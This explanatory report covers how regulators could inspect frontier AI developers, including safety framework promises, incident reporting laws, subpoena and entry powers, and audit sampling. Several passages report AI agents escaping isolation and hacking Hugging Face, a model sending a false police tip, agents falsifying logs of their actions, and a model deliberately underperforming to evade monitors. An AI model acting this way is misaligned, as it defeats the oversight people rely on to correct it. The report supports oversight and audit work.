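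Anthropic also promises access controls for trusted users whom it exempts from the classifiers, and these controls are easier to check. An inspector with no knowledge of biology could pick 30 accounts at random from the list of exempt users and ask to see the approval for each. Any account without one would be a finding.

An inspector cannot check compliance with the xAI sentence, because "may" allows the company to use all of the procedures it mentions or none of them. METR notes that xAI's framework emphasizes numerical benchmarks more than most frameworks do. But a target score of, say, 5% is only useful to an inspector if the company has promised to act when a model misses it.

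Developers have some reason to be vague about which tests they will use. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and a company tied to an obsolete test would waste time on it. A developer can still commit to a precise process for choosing tests. For example, it could promise that a named executive will choose them and record the reasons at least two weeks before release. An inspector could check whether the developer had done this even if the tests changed with every release.

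An inspector would also have to establish which document the law covers. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and says it addresses requirements such as California's in separate compliance frameworks. Breaking a promise in the policy therefore does not automatically breach the statutory framework. The state might still have a case, because California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

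### When the developer rewrites the document

After missing an evaluation deadline in 2024, Anthropic extended the limit from three months to six. Its reason was sensible, since rushed tests can miss a model's capabilities, but no outsider had to agree to the change.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its 2023 policy had included a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. It separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved some of the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic later clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause if it thinks it should.

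Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company conceded that this had not yet happened. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited a lack of effective regulation. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

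Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, describes its authors' first reaction as "rather negative". But it points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that the company added regular risk reports and a promise to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same.

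The argument about competition is serious and explains why a company might not want to pause alone, but it does not make the new policy easier to check. Under the old commitment, though it was loosely worded, an inspector could check whether a company had kept training when its safeguards had fallen behind. Anthropic has replaced that commitment with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. An inspector could find that the company had failed to publish a grade, but could not count a missed goal as a broken promise.

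California's law was already in force when Anthropic made this change, and it would allow a developer to make the same change to its statutory framework. The developer would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. Because of the 30-day window, a developer could also loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new rule on 30 March. The section does not specify which version applied on the day of release.

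Inspectors will therefore need a dated copy of every version. Anthropic issued five between February and July 2026, and any of three could apply to a model released that April, depending on the day. Small edits can matter too. In May 2025 the company changed a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. An inspector who used the older text would have looked for defences the company no longer promised.

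The EU code makes weakening a framework harder, because the revised version must still be state of the art and the provider must record how and why it changed. ARI's floor would go further, because a developer could revise its framework freely but could not go below the federal minimum or remove its conditions for stopping. The floor would also address part of Anthropic's argument, since the company's American competitors would have to meet the same minimum. It might not bind developers abroad, so a company could still argue that stopping would give them the lead.

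## How regulators get information and entry

Officials can check whether a developer follows its safety framework by waiting for reports from the company or its employees, ordering the company to hand over records, or visiting its premises. For frontier developers, American and European officials have to rely almost entirely on reports and written orders. Officials who oversee factories and aircraft makers can usually enter the premises as well.

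### Incident reports

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Starting in January 2027, New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists this deadline among the Act's marked departures from California's law. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

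The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Kodama and Chen list what counts in California:

- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

Only the last category can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception that testers set out to provoke. A California State Assembly analysis notes that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. A developer that finds a thief has copied its model's weights therefore has nothing to report under this law until someone is hurt, when the state can do much less about the theft. Developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must also report, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen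 quote covers only large developers.

A report can be short. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the state's reporting form will cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

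### One break-in and six sets of rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and they were supposed to stay isolated from one another. They found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

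Some general laws also apply to AI companies, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Securities rules require listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data.

| Rule | Position in July 2026 | Deadline | Did it require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
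| California | In force | 15 days | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York | Not yet in force | 72 hours | No. From 2027 a similar case would probably raise the same question as in California |
| EU code | OpenAI had signed it, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's model rules until August | 5 days | Probably, if the duty extends to an unreleased model |
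| US securities rules | In force | 4 business days after the company finds the incident material | Only from a listed company |
| State data breach laws | In force | Varies | Only if the breach exposed certain personal information |
| General federal duty for AI developers | None | None | No |

Under California law, the answer depends on whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI or merely exploited a gap that nobody had noticed. The exception for tests may not help OpenAI, because it was testing for hacking, not deception. OpenAI disclosed the episode publicly, so the uncertainty did little damage here, but a company that wanted to keep quiet would have had a respectable legal argument for doing so.

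Deadlines that run from discovery also do little to make a company look for incidents. In another 2026 case, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). If the tip had counted as a critical safety incident, which it almost certainly did not, the 15-day deadline would have started running in September, not July.

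### Is there a federal duty to report?

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had formed the month before, told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It was responding to Anthropic, which had just reported that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried 2026), calls notification "not optional" but cites no statute or regulation and names no penalty. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord that several AI companies had signed with Trump. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland 2026) describes that accord as nonbinding.

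The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, the job of building a reporting system. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. A company that ignores the demand officials announced in October therefore breaks no federal reporting rule that anyone has identified. The Biden administration's reporting duty, by contrast, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defence, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

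A company that ignores the demand could still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about safety, and prosecutors can use ordinary computer crime laws. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, existing cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone responsible for what an AI agent does.

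The October guidance has a better definition than California's. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also calls for reports of near misses. Both the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications seem to fit the definition. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's Act lets the state accept a suitable federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rule, so the definition could eventually gain some legal force through the states.

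In November the task force changed its approach and urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability over cyber incidents for at least 12 months, to encourage reporting. Plaintiffs and prosecutors can use candid reports, so companies have a reason to write them carefully or not at all. Aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. Pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a system NASA runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation. It does not waive penalties for crimes, accidents or late reports. A similar arrangement for AI companies would make sense if it had similar limits. Without them, a company could report a serious failure it had long known about and expect lenient treatment.

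### Employees who come forward

A company decides whether an event counts as an incident, and an employee may be the only person able to dispute that decision. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical risks when those staff report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

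Other employees in California have narrower protection. State labour law covers anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including a breach of the developer's own safety framework. It gives less protection to a data centre engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule. New York's Act is weaker, since none of the ten sections that the State Senate lists is about whistleblowers. Employees there depend on the state's general labour law, which does protect reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety.

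In the EU, the AI Office accepts reports through an online whistleblower tool. Signatories of the code promise not to retaliate and to remind their workers of the policy every year. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, if EU law governs their employment contracts. An engineer in San Francisco would normally have to rely on the company's promise and on California law.

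A lawsuit against SpaceX shows how slowly these protections can work. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns about Grok, shortly before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. California's AI whistleblower rules took effect only in January 2026, so the suit presumably relies on older law. Kim says he raised his concerns inside the company, which would not have informed a regulator, and they reached the public nine months after he lost his job.

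### Orders to hand over information

The EU's AI Office can request information from providers of general-purpose AI models without waiting for a report. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against these providers wherever they are based. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence, punishable by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

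Articles 91 and 92 of the Act set out a procedure:

1. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange about the model, its testing and its safeguards.
2. The Commission sends a formal request. It has to give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.
3. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.
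4. For the evaluation, the Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.

The sequence keeps the Office from demanding source code arbitrarily, but it also allows several rounds of correspondence with a company before anyone tests the model. An investigation into systemic risk is faster because the Office does not have to find the paperwork inadequate first.

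The Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation in the first four months of these powers. It may have sent requests for information, which it does not have to publish. The Office can also learn much informally, because most large developers have signed the code and would rather answer a question than receive a formal demand.

California and New York have not given any office a comparable power to test models. Their attorneys general can subpoena documents in an investigation under general state law, but they first need a reason to investigate.

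### How New York City made SpaceX testify

The New York City Council has no AI inspectors, but it can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce documents. In mid-September 2026 its Speaker, Julie Menin, asked five AI companies to appear at a safety hearing on 5 October. Meta agreed. Google and Anthropic declined by the 25 September deadline, so Menin authorised subpoenas for every company except Meta. Before the Council served the subpoenas, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to appear, Anthropic only hours beforehand. SpaceXAI, as SpaceX's AI unit was then called, had not answered, and Menin subpoenaed it on 28 September, according to *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI* (Stan, 2026).

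If a company ignores a subpoena from the Council, the Council has to ask the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to order compliance. SpaceX missed the October 5 hearing but testified at a second one later that month, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026).

Three companies complied after the threat alone, and the fourth gave in within weeks. That is a decent result for a city government, but the Council got testimony, which company representatives can prepare with lawyers, and it has no technical staff to check the answers against the company's logs. False testimony under oath is a crime, but it is hard to prove without those logs. The Council was also gathering information for legislation, including a bill to ban AI systems in the city unless a third party has validated them. A legislature can ask broad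 questions for that purpose, but it cannot check every few months whether a company has fixed a problem.

A regulator with its own subpoena power could do that. American courts generally enforce an agency's demand for records if the agency has authority over the subject, the records are relevant, and the demand is reasonably specific. The company can object in court before it hands anything over. DIGIT's parent department already issues such subpoenas to banks and insurers.

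### Going onto the premises

In the EU, each country's market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market, can inspect firms that sell products containing AI. Under Article 14 of the 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, it can inspect without warning, enter any premises the firm uses for its business, take evidence, and buy samples under a false identity to take apart. Member states may require the authority to get a court's approval first.

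For high-risk systems, the AI Act adds access to documents and to training and test data. An authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted the other evidence. A company that sells software to control a city's gas pressure could receive an unannounced visit once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The maker of a factory robot could receive one under the machinery rules.

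The articles on general-purpose models allow the AI Office to test a model remotely and read whatever the provider sends, but not to enter the provider's laboratory. However, Article 75, as enacted in 2024, gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system when the same company made both the system and the underlying model, as with a developer's own chatbot. An official could then arguably visit the developer's offices in Dublin or Paris to investigate the chatbot, and would be likely to come across evidence about the model. The developer would have good grounds to object if the visit were really about the model. No EU official has a right to enter an office in San Francisco, where much of the relevant work happens.

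EU legislators wrote a clearer inspection power into the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It lets the Commission enter the premises of the largest platforms, copy records, and require explanations of their algorithms. SpaceX's social network X is one of those platforms, so the Commission has a firmer right to enter X's offices to investigate Grok's role on the site than to enter the same company's offices to investigate the Grok model.

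South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives officials a clearer right to enter an AI developer's offices than the AI Office has. Article 40 allows the science ministry to demand materials and send officials into a company's offices to examine books, documents and other items if it finds or suspects a violation or receives a complaint. The ministry needs one of these grounds, so it cannot use the power for routine inspections. The country's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, unless the company might destroy evidence. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

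### Warrants and closely regulated industries

In the United States, any inspectorate for AI developers would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. After learning that nobody had complained, the owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one.

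The decision was a limited setback for inspectors, because a warrant for an administrative inspection does not require evidence that a particular firm has broken the law. The agency can instead show a judge that it chose the firm under a neutral plan, such as inspecting a certain share of businesses in each industry. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the agency can still arrive unannounced.

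Inspectors need no warrant in "closely regulated" industries, where owners know to expect government inspections. The Court set out the modern test in *New York v. Burger* (1987), after police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen vehicles. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also substitute adequately for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and what they can cover, and by limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

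Like New York's new rules for AI developers, its rules for junkyards required owners to register, pay a fee and keep records for officials. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, although they needed licences and were subject to many other rules. It noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It also stressed that those industries posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare.

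AI development would probably not qualify today. The rules are new and fairly light, and neither California nor New York has written an inspection programme into its law, so AI development fails the third part of the *Burger* test. Being new would not permanently disqualify the industry. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that a long history of regulation could not be essential, since otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. If a federal statute licensed frontier developers and set detailed rules for inspecting them, the industry would have a reasonable chance of qualifying.

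Legislators might avoid that risk, and lose very little, by writing a statute that provides for warrants when a company refuses entry. A warrant would also specify in advance which servers and records the inspectors may examine, which matters at a company that holds millions of users' conversations. Access can also be a condition of a licence or certificate. SpaceX's launch licences require it to admit federal observers to its launch sites, and aircraft manufacturers have to let the FAA inspect their factories. Frontier developers, however, hold no licence to which a state could attach such a condition.

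### Trade secrets

Developers object that inspection would expose their most valuable secrets, including training methods that a competitor could copy from a few pages of notes. The laws mostly address this by setting separate rules for what officials and the public may see.

| Law | Protection for the company |
|---|---|
| California | The company may redact trade secrets from published documents, but must describe and justify the redactions where it can, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. |
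| New York | The state's freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. |
| EU | Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. |
| South Korea | The general law on administrative investigations forbids officials to reveal secrets they learn in their work. |
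| US federal law | An official who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime, and public records law exempts confidential business information. |

These rules are a good answer to the complaint that a rival could obtain a company's secrets through a records request. They also weaken the case for withholding information from a regulator, as opposed to the public. Food and drug inspectors have handled secret recipes and manufacturing processes under similar rules for decades.

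Confidentiality rules offer less protection against theft. A government office that collected security plans from every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and a law that punishes officials for leaking does not stop hackers. The sensible precaution is to copy as little as possible. Inspectors can read the most sensitive documents at the company and take away only their findings, which is a practical reason to let them in. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would save each state from building its own system, but the shared platform would need very good security.

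Secrecy also disadvantages people outside the regulator's office. CalMatters (2025) notes that companies often invoke trade secrets to avoid sharing information about their models. California's first annual summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will be anonymised, so readers, including manufacturers that build on these models, will not learn which of them were involved.

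## What an on-site inspection checks

No government is publicly known to have carried out a full on-site safety inspection of a frontier developer. Private evaluators have come closest, in two visits the developers agreed to host. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both visits as involving few people and covering a narrow range of activity.

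SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits.

A full inspection therefore exists only as a design. Brundage and colleagues describe the most ambitious version in their proposal for frontier AI auditing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) covers the narrower job of checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* is fiction in which 10 to 12 federal examiners work permanently at a developer called Unicorn AI. None of the three goes through every step in order, but ordinary auditing practice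 fills most of the gaps.

### Setting the scope

Inspectors begin by writing down which parts of the company they will examine, over what period, and against which version of its safety framework. Brundage and colleagues would have them cover the whole organisation, not only its models. At SpaceX, the scope would also have to specify whether inspectors could look beyond the AI unit to the rocket business if engineers there used Grok on flight software.

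Next, inspectors need a way to assess the company. They can break the framework into separate controls, such as "a second person approves every copy of the model weights", and record whether each one exists and works. Homewood and colleagues also describe grading the company's processes by maturity, or reading the framework as it stands and forming a view. Separate controls would suit a regulator best, since a state seeking a penalty has to show which promise the company broke. Maturity grades are more useful to a company that wants to improve.

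The scope should also set how much the inspectors will take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The group recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and look more broadly at risks across the company.

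At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The group thinks neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. An inspection in 2027 could therefore find mistakes, omissions and clumsy lies, but a clean report would not prove that a determined company had hidden nothing.

### Records, meetings and interviews

Inspectors usually ask for documents before they arrive. Homewood and colleagues sort this material by how close it comes to daily work. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows how the company plans to govern itself, and procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how it carries out its policies. Operational information covers what staff actually do, and technical information comes from code and monitoring systems. Their "minimalist" review uses only structural sources, so it would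 be cheap but would find few problems beyond structural ones, such as a missing committee.

The request should give the company time to gather its records without revealing which decisions the inspectors will select. It should also require the company to keep logs it would otherwise delete. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and would require the developer to explain any refusal.

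Even a cooperative company may give outside reviewers less than they need. METR and Redwood had to ask OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts, and they could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

At the opening meeting, inspectors explain the scope of the inspection to executives and lawyers and meet the liaison who will find people and documents for them. The two sides also agree on practical arrangements. Banks that the European Central Bank inspects, for example, must provide a lockable office with workstations, and its inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. A developer would probably want similar arrangements, with extra rules about phones, notes and anything the inspectors take away.

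Inspectors interview staff to check whether the documents describe what happens in practice. They should talk to the people who run the tests and respond to the alerts, preferably without their managers in the room. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about compliance problems they had not raised with senior management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves. It helps to ask several people separately to describe the same event, because rehearsed answers tend to be vague about who did what and when.

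A standing team can notice changes over time. At Unicorn AI, the lead examiner knows that an internal evaluation now takes two weeks instead of six, so she can ask why. Someone visiting for a week would see a finished evaluation and have nothing to compare it with.

### The evidence and how it can mislead

| What inspectors check | Evidence they want | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training and compute records | Logs from the software that assigns chips to jobs, cloud invoices, and the settings for each run | Totals may leave out failed runs or work that staff filed under another project |
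| Evaluation logs | Full transcripts, with dates, model version, tools and number of attempts | A weak test makes a capable model look harmless |
| Release decisions | The approval and its timestamp, the results available at that moment, and any objections | Staff can write tidy minutes after the event |
| Access to model weights | Current permissions, compared with a log of actual use | A list of authorised people may omit automated accounts and AI agents |
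| Safeguards on internal use | Live monitors, the rules for what they cover, and what happened to each alert | A high coverage figure can leave out the riskiest work |
| Incident files | Original alerts, the investigation, and proof that the fix works | An empty file may mean that nobody was looking |
| The safety team | Headcount and budget over time, reporting lines, and cases where the team delayed something | A senior title may carry no power to stop a release |

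Compute records are most useful when an inspector can compare them with a second source. If invoices show 10 million chip-hours in a quarter and the training logs account for 8 million, the inspector can ask about the other 2 million. But the gap could simply reflect poor bookkeeping. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal computing.

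The settings for a training run can matter more than its size. Anthropic has reported that a configuration error during reinforcement learning made rewards depend partly on the model's private working notes in 8% of training episodes. This could teach a model to leave anything a monitor might object to out of its notes, and an inspector could not detect the problem from the run's total compute.

Evaluation scores depend on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. An inspector who checked only that the tests had taken place would have missed this. Models may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could score badly on purpose and evade even monitors designed to detect this.

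Someone also has to decide when testing is finished. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety depends on such judgements, and that nobody requires developers to disclose them as decisions. An inspector can ask who stopped the tests, what was left on the list, and whether a release date had already been set. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a deadline. Timestamps are a good way to look for this pressure, because an approval timestamped before the last test result needs an explanation.

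An inspector checking internal safeguards needs a list of everything that staff have exempted from monitoring, with reasons, as well as the percentage of traffic that monitoring misses. The percentage alone can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but in the Hugging Face case, the monitors that read its agents' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations involved, and the company's monitoring did not identify the break-in.

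Monitors also have to detect bad behaviour, and someone has to act on their alerts. METR found that giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour they caught from 52% to 80%. But a later filter can discard an alert before anyone reads it, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review stages of its process. An inspector could choose some old alerts, trace each one to the person who dealt with it, and note how long that took. The check of the incident files should also cover any alert that nobody dealt with.

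The safety team's authority is harder to document. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. An organisation chart would probably not show this. The best evidence would be an occasion when the safety team wanted to delay a release and the product team did not. If nobody can remember one, the inspector should ask whether the two teams have always agreed or the safety team has learned not to object.

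### Sampling decisions

A large developer makes far more decisions than an inspector can read. Suppose its framework requires a second person to review every request to give an AI agent new permissions, and staff skipped the review in 2% of the logged decisions. One decision picked at random has a 98% chance of being in order. The chance that all 60 decisions in a random sample are in order is 0.98^60, or about 30%, so the chance of finding at least one skipped review is

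1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 70%.

To reach 95%, the inspector needs a sample large enough that 0.98^n falls to 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3, so 149 decisions.

| Share of decisions that skipped the step | Chance that a sample of 60 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a long log. If the log contains only 500 decisions, a sample of 60 has a slightly higher chance, just over 72%, of including at least one of the ten bad ones.

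If inspectors randomly sample 60 decisions and find no skipped reviews, that is good evidence that staff skip the review less than about 5% of the time, but weak evidence about anything rarer. That may be enough for routine paperwork, but not for a step where a single failure could let someone copy the model's weights. For such a step, software should check every entry for a missing signature, and inspectors should spend their time on what software cannot easily judge, such as whether the second reviewer read the request. They can also sample decisions from the week before a major release, as long as they do not treat the error rate in that sample as typical.

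These calculations depend on the inspector drawing the sample at random from a complete log. If the company chose the 60 decisions itself, it could take them all from the 98% that were in order, and the chance of finding a problem would drop from 70% to zero. Even an honest employee who tries to help by picking well-documented examples will tend to leave out the decisions that were not in order.

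An incomplete log can also hide skipped reviews if the people who skip them don't record their decisions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions were made without the review, and 15 of those 20 were never logged. The log then contains 985 decisions, only five of them unreviewed, and a random sample of 60 has just over a one-in-four chance of including any of the five. If all 20 are missing, an inspector who reads the entire log will still find none of them.

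In the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because some of the agents' computing environments had reset or shut down early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their own commands and results.

Inspectors can test a log for gaps by checking it against another record. For example, they could pick 60 current permissions from the system that grants them and look for the matching decisions in the log. The examiners in Americans for Responsible Innovation's scenario apply the same idea on a larger scale. Each quarter they make their own estimates of how far Unicorn AI has automated its research, and the regulator compares them with the company's figures.

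### What inspectors gain by being there

Some evidence exists only while a system is running. During its visit to Anthropic, METR found a flaw in how the company's monitoring system attributed agents' activity, which made some of that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of its system for outsiders to test, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders may not be able to verify that it matches the original. Developers also change their internal systems so often that a copy would soon be out of date.

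On-site inspectors can watch controls operate instead of reading about them. They might ask an engineer without the right permissions to request the model weights, and check whether the request is blocked. They can also run harmless test activity through the live monitors, or spend an afternoon with the person who handles alerts. If an answer seems odd, they can check it with a colleague nearby.

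Security is another reason to visit. Remote testers often need credentials sent over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy weights or remove safety controls. On-site inspectors can use the company's own computers instead.

Inspectors can do much of the work without a visit, such as reading board minutes, analysing exported logs and interviewing willing staff by video. METR has tested developers' unreleased internal models remotely, through a programming interface. Charnock and colleagues favour on-site work but accept that evaluators could in theory do the job remotely if they had the same access as a remote employee. Nobody has compared on-site and remote inspectors who had the same permissions, so the two visits so far are better evidence that deep access helps than that physical presence does.

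Even on site, inspectors can have more material than they can read themselves. The OpenAI visit grew from a planned two days to six. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. An inspectorate would need to budget for computing as well as travel.

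Visiting inspectors create security risks because they overhear conversations and see things outside their scope. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Escorts, activity logs and limits on working for competitors would reduce the risks. These measures might make an inspector less likely than an ordinary employee to take secrets to a rival, since the employee may be free to work there.

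### Findings, reply and follow-up

A draft finding should set out what the company promised, what the inspectors found and the gap between the two, so that the company can dispute each part. Both sides can check a finding such as "The company promised in its framework that staff would review serious alerts within a day, and 9 of the 60 alerts sampled took longer", whereas "Monitoring is inadequate" gives the company little to answer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions.

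At Unicorn AI, government testers find that a new model is better at hacking than the company's tests suggested, and that it has crossed a threshold in the company's framework. The lead examiner sends a findings letter to the chief safety officer, who has seven days to reply. The company submits a plan to test the model harder, repeat its evaluation and add safeguards. Meanwhile, it stops using the model internally, as its framework requires once a model crosses the threshold. The exchange takes a few weeks and stays confidential.

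METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes an exchange that took longer than seven days. Anthropic shared confidential material on 6 March, METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and the two final versions followed on 27 April. Anthropic therefore had more than a month to respond to the main criticisms, even though the review covered only one section of one report. Seven days looks too short to settle anything more complicated than a paperwork error, although it may be long enough for a company to stop doing something dangerous while the argument continues.

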